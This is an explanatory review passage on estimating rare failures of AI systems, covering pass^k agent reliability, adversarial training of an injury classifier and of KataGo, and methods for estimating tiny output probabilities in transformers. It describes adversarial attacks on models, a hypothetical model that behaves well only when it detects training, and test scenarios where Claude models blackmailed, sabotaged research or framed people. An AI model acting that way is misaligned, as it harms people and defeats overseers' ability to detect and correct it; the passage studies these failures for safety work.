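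The interquartile mean also discards the evidence of rare failures, which averaging has already diluted. In Agarwal and colleagues' Atari study, each run's score was the average of 100 episodes. Suppose researchers trained 20 policies that all behaved like the agent in the example. About two would fail during their 100 episodes, and each of those two would usually score 89 instead of 100. The interquartile mean drops the lowest five scores, so it would be exactly 100 in 99 cases out of 100.

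Trimming can also hide rare failures in learning curves. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the top and bottom quarters of the runs at every time step, then smooths the curve over 50 steps. A collapse that affects fewer than a quarter of the runs at any one time doesn't appear in such a plot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the interquartile mean because outliers can inflate the ordinary mean and overstate typical performance. This is a good reason to exclude lucky high scores, but the method removes low scores too.

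Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know which algorithm tends to do better, and the interquartile mean suits that question. They also recommended performance profiles, which keep low scores visible by plotting the share of runs that exceed each score. But these profiles show only run averages, and a developer about to release one policy needs to know how it performs in individual episodes. *Let's Play Again* (2019) appears to have been the first study of how much the results of a single trained deep-learning agent vary. It found that agents trained from different seeds had differently shaped score distributions, which can affect the choice of agent to keep.

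Measuring the worst outcomes across training runs rather than across episodes can reverse a comparison between two algorithms. Suppose algorithm A produces 99 policies that always return 100 and one that always returns -1,000, while every policy from algorithm B returns -1,000 in one episode out of 100 and 100 in the rest. Both algorithms have a mean of 89. Across training runs, the worst 1% averages -1,000 for A and 89 for B, so A looks far riskier. But a single test episode would reveal A's bad policy, and the developer could release any of the others, whereas every policy from B would continue to fail occasionally after release.

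### Success on every attempt

Most tests of language agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, score each attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0). A quantile of these scores can only be 0 or 1, and CVaR mostly restates the success rate. Researchers have instead asked whether an agent succeeds every time.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. A task with success probability ρᵢ contributes ρᵢ^k to that average. The paper's benchmark consists of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model, follows a written company policy, and changes a database. The agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state and its replies contain the required information.

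Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how likely they are to succeed k times in a row on a randomly chosen task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of eight successes in a row. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest has a 90% chance for any k. For any other agent with a 90% average, the chance falls between these two.

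GPT-4o, the best agent in Yao and colleagues' tests, averaged 61% on the retail tasks, but its average chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task was below 25%. If its success rate had been the same on every task, that chance would have been only 2%, so it must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and much less reliable on others. The agents were set to always pick the most likely next piece of text, while the simulated customer's wording varied at random. Much of the inconsistency may therefore have come from differences in the customer's phrasing.

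To estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n attempts, Yao and colleagues use the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes, which is correct on average. Raising the observed success rate c/n to the power k is simpler but overestimates pass^k on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the kth power more than a rate that is too low by the same amount reduces it. With 20 attempts at a task that succeeds 90% of the time, the true chance of 20 straight successes is 12%, but the simple method gives 26% on average.

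In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the share of tasks each model completed in all 20 attempts. The published pass^20 figures are a few points higher for most models because they use the simpler method.

| Model | Average success | At least one success in 20 | All 20 successful |
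|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt for over three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3 did. Which is better depends on what happens after a failure. If someone can easily check the result and try again, Kimi-K3 is more useful, because it completed all but 31 of the tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra never completed 147. If the first attempt takes effect immediately, GPT-6 Astra's failures are easier to manage, because a company can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person.

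Errors in the test have a large effect on these figures. If the simulated customer spoiled 2% of attempts, a perfect agent would complete 20 in a row only 67% of the time. Li and colleagues had two language models check the customer's replies, and the models flagged 6.3% of follow-up messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged messages and confirmed only about half. Flags were more common in conversations with GPT-5.4 (10.4%) than with Claude Opus 5 (1.7%), which may account for a little of the gap between the two agents' results.

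A metric that requires success on all k attempts at a task mainly detects common failures when k is 8 or 20. An agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts would still score 99.8% at k = 20, and 20 successes in a row on one task are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%.

### Has reliability kept pace?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took a broader view, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

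| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
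| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, with five runs per task. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but the overall reliability score, an average of the first three groups, improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

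Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and their confidence matched their success rates better. But they were not consistently better at identifying which tasks they would fail, and on GAIA some of the newest were worse at it. Most models coped well with tool failures, yet many did worse when the task was simply reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

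The formula may account for part of the slow progress in consistency. For a task with success rate p, Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency as (2p - 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% on a task falls from 0.64 to 0, even though the new version is better. This is a drawback of their choice to measure reliability independently of accuracy. They also note that capable models are sure to be reliable only when their accuracy is nearly perfect, which current agents have not achieved on realistic tasks.

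Counting the tasks a model completes on every attempt avoids this drawback, because the count can only rise as success rates rise. Li and colleagues' results show much faster progress by that measure. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 70 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 completed 241. GPT-5.2 completed 44 and GPT-6 Astra 231, although the average success rate rose only from 46% to 58%. The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so both studies may be right about the models they covered. However, each pair is only one comparison on one benchmark, and GPT-5.6-sol did worse than GPT-5.4.

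A rising average can also hide tasks on which a model has got worse. Milletarì and Kundu analysed a version of Qwen3.8-27B further trained on this kind of task. Its average success on the banking tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but its observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls will be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, the further training made success more consistent but hardly increased the number of tasks the model could solve at least once.

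Comparisons between models need error margins. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a standard set of software-repair tasks. The average from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a published gain of two or three points could be noise. Repeating the same tasks reduces this noise but doesn't measure how a model would perform on other tasks. In an example by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, treating all 400 attempts as independent made the standard error about a third of the correct value.

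None of this work measures rare severe failures directly. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because violations are "inherently a *tail phenomenon*" that averaging would obscure. But their safety score is also a mean, equal to one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the most severe violations in 1% of tasks give the same score, 0.99, as the mildest violations in 4%. Five runs of 26 airline tasks also give only 130 episodes, too few to rule out a 2% rate of severe violations.

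### Choosing between means and tail measures

There are good reasons to report the mean. It takes little testing to estimate and is stable from one test to the next. It is also easy to compare across studies, because nobody has to choose what share of outcomes counts as the worst. An evaluator can combine the means of separate tests, but not their CVaRs. The mean is also the right measure when harms are small and add up. If a shop's agent occasionally refunds a few dollars too much, the shop cares about the total loss, which is the number of refunds times the average error.

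Tail measures are useful when good outcomes do not cancel out harms. If a success scores 100 points and a failure scores -1,000, ten successes offset one failure in the mean. That is reasonable if the points are money in one account, but not if the failure bankrupts the operator or kills somebody who gained nothing from the successes. Tail measures also help regulators and insurers, who may need to know how severe the worst cases are before anyone has agreed on how to weigh them against the good ones.

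In principle, the mean can account for rare severe failures if they are penalised heavily enough. But people must agree on the penalty, and the mean is then only as reliable as the estimate of the failure probability. Tail measures do not improve that estimate. They reduce the need for agreement but do not remove it, because someone still has to choose what share of outcomes counts as the tail and how to measure severity.

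The choice of summary matters less if evaluators publish, for each policy, the number of episodes and the number of failures at each level of severity. Readers can then decide how heavily to weight each level, and work out an upper limit on the rate of any kind of failure that never occurred.

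## Training against known failures, and what remained, from 2022

A developer who has found a failure can train the system not to repeat it. Adversarial training does this repeatedly. An adversary, which may be a person or a program, searches for inputs on which the current model fails. The developer adds those inputs to the training data with the correct responses, retrains the model, and has the adversary search for failures in the new version. An adversary can supply failures that ordinary training might never produce, whereas Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer held only failures that the agent had run into by itself.

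### The injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tried this on a deliberately simple task. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. A language model proposed a sentence, and a smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely it was to describe an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. The system failed when the classifier let through a sentence in which a character was injured.

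The researchers set the threshold as low as they could without human raters finding the stories noticeably worse. The classifier then accepted a sentence only if it put the probability of harm below about 0.2%, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that it scored as harmless, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce thousands more. For the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. About 19,000 passages from these attacks replaced ordinary ones in the final classifier's training data.

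| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a new failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find one with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The first row comes from 100,033 ordinary passages, and two misses are too few to show whether the training helped. A classifier with half the original miss rate would still miss two or more injuries in about a quarter of such tests. The researchers would have needed about 1.2 million labelled passages for a halving of the miss rate to equal two standard errors. The miss rate was low in large part because of the strict threshold, which the first classifier also had.

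The increase in search time is much clearer, but its meaning is uncertain. Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' passages. The contractors had to get the classifier's score as low as possible, so they tended to write borderline injuries. After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to find a blatant injury that the classifier missed, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, below the threshold.

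Ziegler and colleagues also tested the earlier classifiers on the passages that fooled the final one, and most of the passages fooled them too. Most of the remaining failures had therefore been present from the start, and training on the earlier attacks had not removed them.

### Ordinary use and a determined searcher

The two kinds of measurement in the table can change independently. Someone searching for failures needs to find only one input on which the system fails, however rare that input is in ordinary use, as with Ruderman and colleagues' mazes.

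Suppose a system fails on a common type of input, which accounts for nearly all its failures in ordinary use, and also on some strange strings that no ordinary user would type. Training on the common type makes the system much safer for ordinary users, but somebody who searches for strange strings will find them as quickly as before. Training on the strange strings makes that search slower but hardly changes how often the system fails for ordinary users. Which result matters more depends on who uses the system. If some users are trying to make it fail, the strange strings are part of its real use, and how likely they are to appear depends on how hard they are to find.

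### Losing at Go to a weak player

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, is a clear example of a system with strong average performance and an exploitable weakness. It plays far better than any human when it has time to search ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but during training it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

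The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After the equivalent of 20 days of training on one graphics processor, it won 99.9% of games in which KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games this way, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a different weakness. This adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture.

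This second adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a strength well above that of the best humans. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. But it was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and the researchers knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before.

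Searching more positions per move helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched 10 million per move. A search that large takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring strategy was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only a little. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network with much more search, using a slight variation of the strategy.

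Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They first examined later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more of these positions. For the second defence, they put KataGo through nine rounds of adversarial training, with a new adversary in each. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

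| Defence | New adversary | Positions the defender searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions, to December 2023 | An unrelated trick | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Ring strategy | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series, with extra training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same one | 4,096 | 4% |
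| Different network | Ring strategy | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of games to any adversary it had trained against. But the separately trained adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions, found another form of the ring strategy using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. The variations looked much alike to a human player, who could counter them equally easily. The program seems to have learned to handle particular examples of the ring without learning the general idea.

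### What the search cannot reach

These results suggest more generally that each round of adversarial training removes failures the search can find, leaving a growing share that it cannot. If evaluators then use the same search to judge the system, they will underestimate the risk.

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses, and a search can find the inputs that cause 90% of those failures. If training removes all of these failures and changes nothing else, the true rate falls to one in 100,000. The search now finds no failures, so an evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the rate was zero. Random trials could still reveal the remaining failures, but it would take 100,000 trials on average to see one.

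Some failures may be impossible to find with any practical search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. They propose training a model to lower an estimated probability of failure directly, which can be done without finding an example of a failure. Another possibility is to fine-tune a model so that its remaining failures are easier to predict.

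The argument's weak point is its assumption that training against a known failure changes nothing else. A model that learns why one response was wrong may also avoid related mistakes that nobody has found. Recent experiments on whether this happens have had mixed results.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models for tasks such as spam detection. They attacked the models by adding a short string of text to the end of each message, chosen to make the model misclassify it. Each round of training added 200 new examples of these attacks. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and to below 5% with further rounds.

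The protection carried over to a weaker search method that also added text at the end of the message. Larger models kept most of the protection when the adversary inserted the text slightly earlier. No model reliably resisted text at the beginning, even though the adversary found that text with the search method used in training.

Anthropic found a similar limit with its Claude models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of runs. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that avoided the harmful act, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this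 data lowered it to about 1%.

However, training on scenarios like the test's did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

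Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a very different dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. With about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this data, they matched the result they had obtained with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also showed the least overall misbehaviour in the audits.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the strongest evidence against the assumption. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's beliefs and invented facts. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. Models trained with the highest-scoring method for each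 failure also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents did not know about. Selected methods reduced nearly all the failures in open-ended audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Varied training can therefore reduce failures that developers have not found, at least when those failures resemble known ones. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks tested the same ten kinds of failure, so success on them does not show that training on one kind, such as deception, would prevent an unknown kind of harm. The failures in both 2026 studies were also common enough to measure with ordinary tests, so neither study shows whether a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would become rarer.

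Evaluators should keep some tests and search methods out of training. They should also avoid repeatedly adjusting the training until a reserved test improves, because the test is then guiding the training.

### When a higher cost is enough

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that it is useful even if some failures remain, because repeated rounds make those failures harder to find. The contractors took twice as long to find missed injuries after the model was trained this way. In Go, the researchers used about a hundred times as much computing on the second adversary as on the first, though part of the increase came from training it to beat KataGo with search. Against the program that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training, the separately trained adversary stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days and won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions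 per move. The original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended program at that level of search.

The defender also needs computing for each round, and in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. Howe and colleagues found that when a defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the computing used for the attack. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, defence would take less computing than attack for large enough models.

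A higher cost is enough when failures happen only if someone looks for them, and finding one costs more than it is worth. If an attack costs c to find, works m times before the developer blocks it, and gains the attacker g each time, it is unprofitable when

c > mg.

Reuse makes this condition hard to meet. If an attacker spends 26 minutes finding a failure that then works 100 times, the search averages only about 16 seconds per use. People also learned the Go strategy and used it against several other programs. Developers can reduce m by monitoring for attacks and blocking them quickly, which may be cheaper than another round of training. These measures are not enough if a single success would be catastrophic and the attacker is able to carry out the search.

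The effort needed to search for a failure also doesn't protect ordinary users, who run into failures by accident. Adversarial training helps them only if it lowers the failure probability in normal use. Ziegler thought more frequent rounds of training might eventually do so. He reasoned that once a classifier could recognise artificial-looking attacks, the contractors would have to write passages indistinguishable from ordinary stories, and training on those should reduce ordinary failures too. His team updated the classifier only once during its final attack, so the experiment did not test this idea.

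## Estimating how often an input triggers a rare output in a language model, from 2024

Adversarial training makes failures harder to find, but it does not tell a developer how often the remaining ones will occur. In 2024, Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed estimating that frequency directly and called the task low probability estimation. The evaluator specifies a model M, a distribution of inputs, and a test C that equals 1 if an output is the unwanted one and 0 if it is not. The aim is to estimate

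Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

for an input x drawn from the distribution, when this probability is too small for naive sampling. An evaluator who sees no failures in 65,000 runs gets an estimate of zero whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. Over a trillion uses, a probability of 10^-10 means about 100 failures, while 10^-20 almost certainly means none.

Wu and Hilton cared about behaviour that never appears in training partly because a released model may process far more inputs than it did in training. A catastrophe could therefore be too rare for training to suppress and still happen after release. The inputs may also change after release, for instance because somebody searches for harmful ones.

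The hardest case is a model that looks for signs that it is still in training and behaves well only during training. Here they suggest a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive after release. Catastrophe would then have to be defined so strictly that random text could not cause one by accident. The probabilities could also be extremely small. If the trigger were a particular string of ten tokens, and each token were drawn uniformly from 50,000, only about one input in 10^47 would begin with that string.

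### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on a problem small enough to check by brute force. They used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind modern language models. Given a string of tokens, each model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary. The researchers always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so all the randomness came from the input. The rare event was the model outputting one chosen token, the target.

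The researchers built eight distributions of inputs 21 to 34 tokens long, drawing each token independently. One distribution produced hexadecimal digits, another produced English words in random order, and a third produced capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed" or "She screamed". The researchers developed the methods on four distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

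To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5 for each model and distribution, except that the hexadecimal distribution had only 159 suitable targets on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer one. Each method could make about 2^16 (65,536) model calls per target. With that budget, naive sampling would have about a 1 in 2 chance of producing a target of probability 10^-5 at least once, and about a 1 in 150 chance for a target of probability 10^-7.

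### Searching for inputs that trigger the target

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They differ in how they turn the original distribution p into a new distribution q, in which the target is more common.

Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds of each token separately. It runs the model on a batch of 256 inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token, in each position, would raise the target's logit on average. Calling this score s, it sets

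q(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(s/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the scores change the odds. With T at 1, if one token scores 2 points higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by 7.4. The method draws the next batch from the new distribution, updates the scores, and continues for 256 batches. The updates are needed because a token's effect depends on the tokens around it, which change as q changes.

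The weight of an input is the product of the weights of its tokens, so a few thousand draws can produce an estimate of a very small probability. If an input has 30 tokens and each is twice as likely under q as under p, the input's weight is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion.

ITGIS can miss combinations. Suppose the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match. No single token then helps much on average, so the scores reveal little. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input x by the target's logit:

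q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(logit(x)/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it proposes tokens from a program that searches for jailbreaks. They ran 32 walks of 3,072 steps and discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, because early steps still depend on where the walk began.

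The weight p(x)/q(x) also requires the constant Z that makes q sum to 1. Since q(x) equals p(x) exp(logit(x)/T)/Z, the average of exp(-logit(x)/T) over draws from q is 1/Z. The method can therefore estimate Z from inputs it has already drawn.

More generally, any method of searching for failures can be used for importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced samplers might have performed better than these two. The researchers did not try them because they were more interested in methods that need no search.

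### Turning n samples into n²

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works with the numbers inside the model. Just before it chooses a token, each of these transformers has an activation, a list of 512 numbers that a fixed matrix converts into logits. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and different directions are uncorrelated.
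3. Choose one direction, and split each activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, to make n² artificial activations.
5. Report the share of these that would give the target the highest logit.

Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusual, and that each is unusual independently with a probability of one in 10,000. The true probability of the target is then 10^-8. Among 65,536 runs, about 6.6 have an unusual a and about 6.6 have an unusual b, but almost certainly no run has both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 successes among 4.3 billion pairs, a proportion of 10^-8. For each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the computer can sort the a values and count those inside the interval instead of checking every pair.

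The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the output. If the target requires only an extremely unusual a, recombination doesn't help, because it can only reuse values of a that some run has already produced. In Wu and Hilton's example, a and b are normally distributed numbers, and the target appears when their weighted sum passes a threshold. If the target's probability is 10^-9, the method needs about 10^9 samples when only a matters, 100,000 when b has twice the weight of a, and 32,000 when the weights are equal.

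Because a covers one direction and b covers 511, b would have nearly all the influence for most choices of direction. Wu and Hilton therefore choose the direction of the shortest step from the average activation to an activation that produces the target.

The method also assumes that a and b are independent, but rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Large values of a might still occur mainly with particular values of b. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main source of error.

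For comparison, they included a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then extrapolates to where the gap closes.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Ordinary squared error is nearly useless for comparing these methods. An estimator that answered zero for every target would have a squared error below 10^-10. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

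loss = r − ln r − 1.

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 times too high | 3.6 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 |
| Exact | 0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 |
| Zero | Infinite |

This loss comes from a proper scoring rule, under which an estimator does best on average by reporting its expected value for the probability. Suppose an evaluator thinks a failure probability is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-9. The expected value is about 5 × 10^-6, which is the right figure for predicting the number of failures. Squared error in the logarithm, a common alternative, would favor an answer of 10^-7, which is 50 times lower.

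Importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no input that triggers the target, and an estimate of zero has infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it, and chose a, b and c for each method and distribution to minimise the loss. The constant b turns a zero into a small positive number. To limit overfitting, they scored each target with an adjustment fitted to the other targets.

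### The ranking and the size of the model

Wu and Hilton also reported squared errors in the logarithm, which are easier to interpret. Converted into the factor by which a typical adjusted estimate was wrong, they are:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the logit gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
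| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The methods rank in the same order for each model under the Itakura–Saito loss. The best constant guess replaces naive sampling, which would return zero for most targets.

ITGIS was the most accurate method on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, and the two were almost equal on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. ITGIS and QLD both became less accurate as the models grew, which is discouraging for their use on larger models, although three small models are not enough to establish a trend.

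Results also varied by distribution. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for a repetitive word pattern but 2.08 for hexadecimal digits, where a constant guess had a loss of 2.48. An evaluator would not know in advance how well MHIS would do on a new distribution.

The benchmark is far simpler than real use. Its tokens are independent, unlike those of real text, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it. More important failures usually involve long answers or sequences of actions. Wu and Hilton note that the definition can cover these, for example by asking another language model whether code contains a bug, but they did not test such cases.

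### Failures that no search can find

Importance sampling did best in these tests, but Wu and Hilton are more interested in methods like QLD, because importance sampling works only if it finds an input that causes the failure. Their counterexample is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output would take far too much computation, so importance sampling would return zero. But the outputs behave like random bits, so anyone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability of a given output as 2^-256.

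The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a program that detects catastrophes. Suppose the program raises an alarm only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of an alarm is then 10^-18. An evaluator could estimate each condition's probability to within about 10% with 100 million samples, whereas seeing all three conditions together once would take about 10^18 samples.

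These estimates are best guesses and aren't guaranteed to be accurate. If the three conditions had a common cause, multiplying their probabilities could give an estimate that is far too low. No efficient method is likely to work on every possible network, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Telling whether that network's failure probability is zero or just tiny is then as hard as finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. A practical method would have to rely on regularities in the networks that developers train.

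Wu and Hilton also see a use for these estimates in training. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's parameters, a developer can use gradient descent to lower it. With importance sampling, only the inputs that caused the failure contribute to the estimate, so lowering it means finding such inputs and training the model to respond differently, which is adversarial training. An estimate from QLD can be above zero even if no input in the sample produced the target, so a developer could in principle train against a failure that nobody has seen. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) had already discussed the shortcomings of adversarial training and methods that do not depend on particular inputs.

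Training a network to lower the estimate would address the shortage of signal that lets failures return in the forgetting cycle, because the estimate could rise before any failure occurred. However, training would also exploit any errors in the estimate. For example, a network could lower its QLD estimate by changing how a and b are related, without lowering the true probability. Wu and Hilton did not test this kind of training.

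### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object to adjusting the estimates before scoring them. Choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities of other rare events on the same model and distribution, which an evaluator of a real system would not have. They propose a loss that remains finite when an estimate is zero, so that no adjustment is necessary. For a true probability p, it is

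∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^α dt,

where t runs over the values between p and the estimate. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero. With ε at 0, an α of 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, once each target's loss is rescaled so that the same relative error counts equally at every probability. An α of 1.5 gives equal losses to estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low, and larger values penalise underestimates more.

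The choice of ε largely determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. With Parulekar and Liu's main setting of ε for an α of 1.5, the penalty is about 30 if the true probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5.

They also introduce a new estimator, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. Splitting relies on many small random changes, which are not possible in text because replacing even one token can alter the output completely. Activations are lists of numbers, so they can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

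The method first runs the model on 65,536 inputs, records the activations, and rescales them as QLD does. It takes 2,000 of these and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the top logit when the score reaches zero. At each level it keeps and copies the highest-scoring 40%, then proposes 900 small changes to each copy, which tend to pull it back towards typical activations. Estimating a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels, since 0.4^23 is a little under 10^-9.

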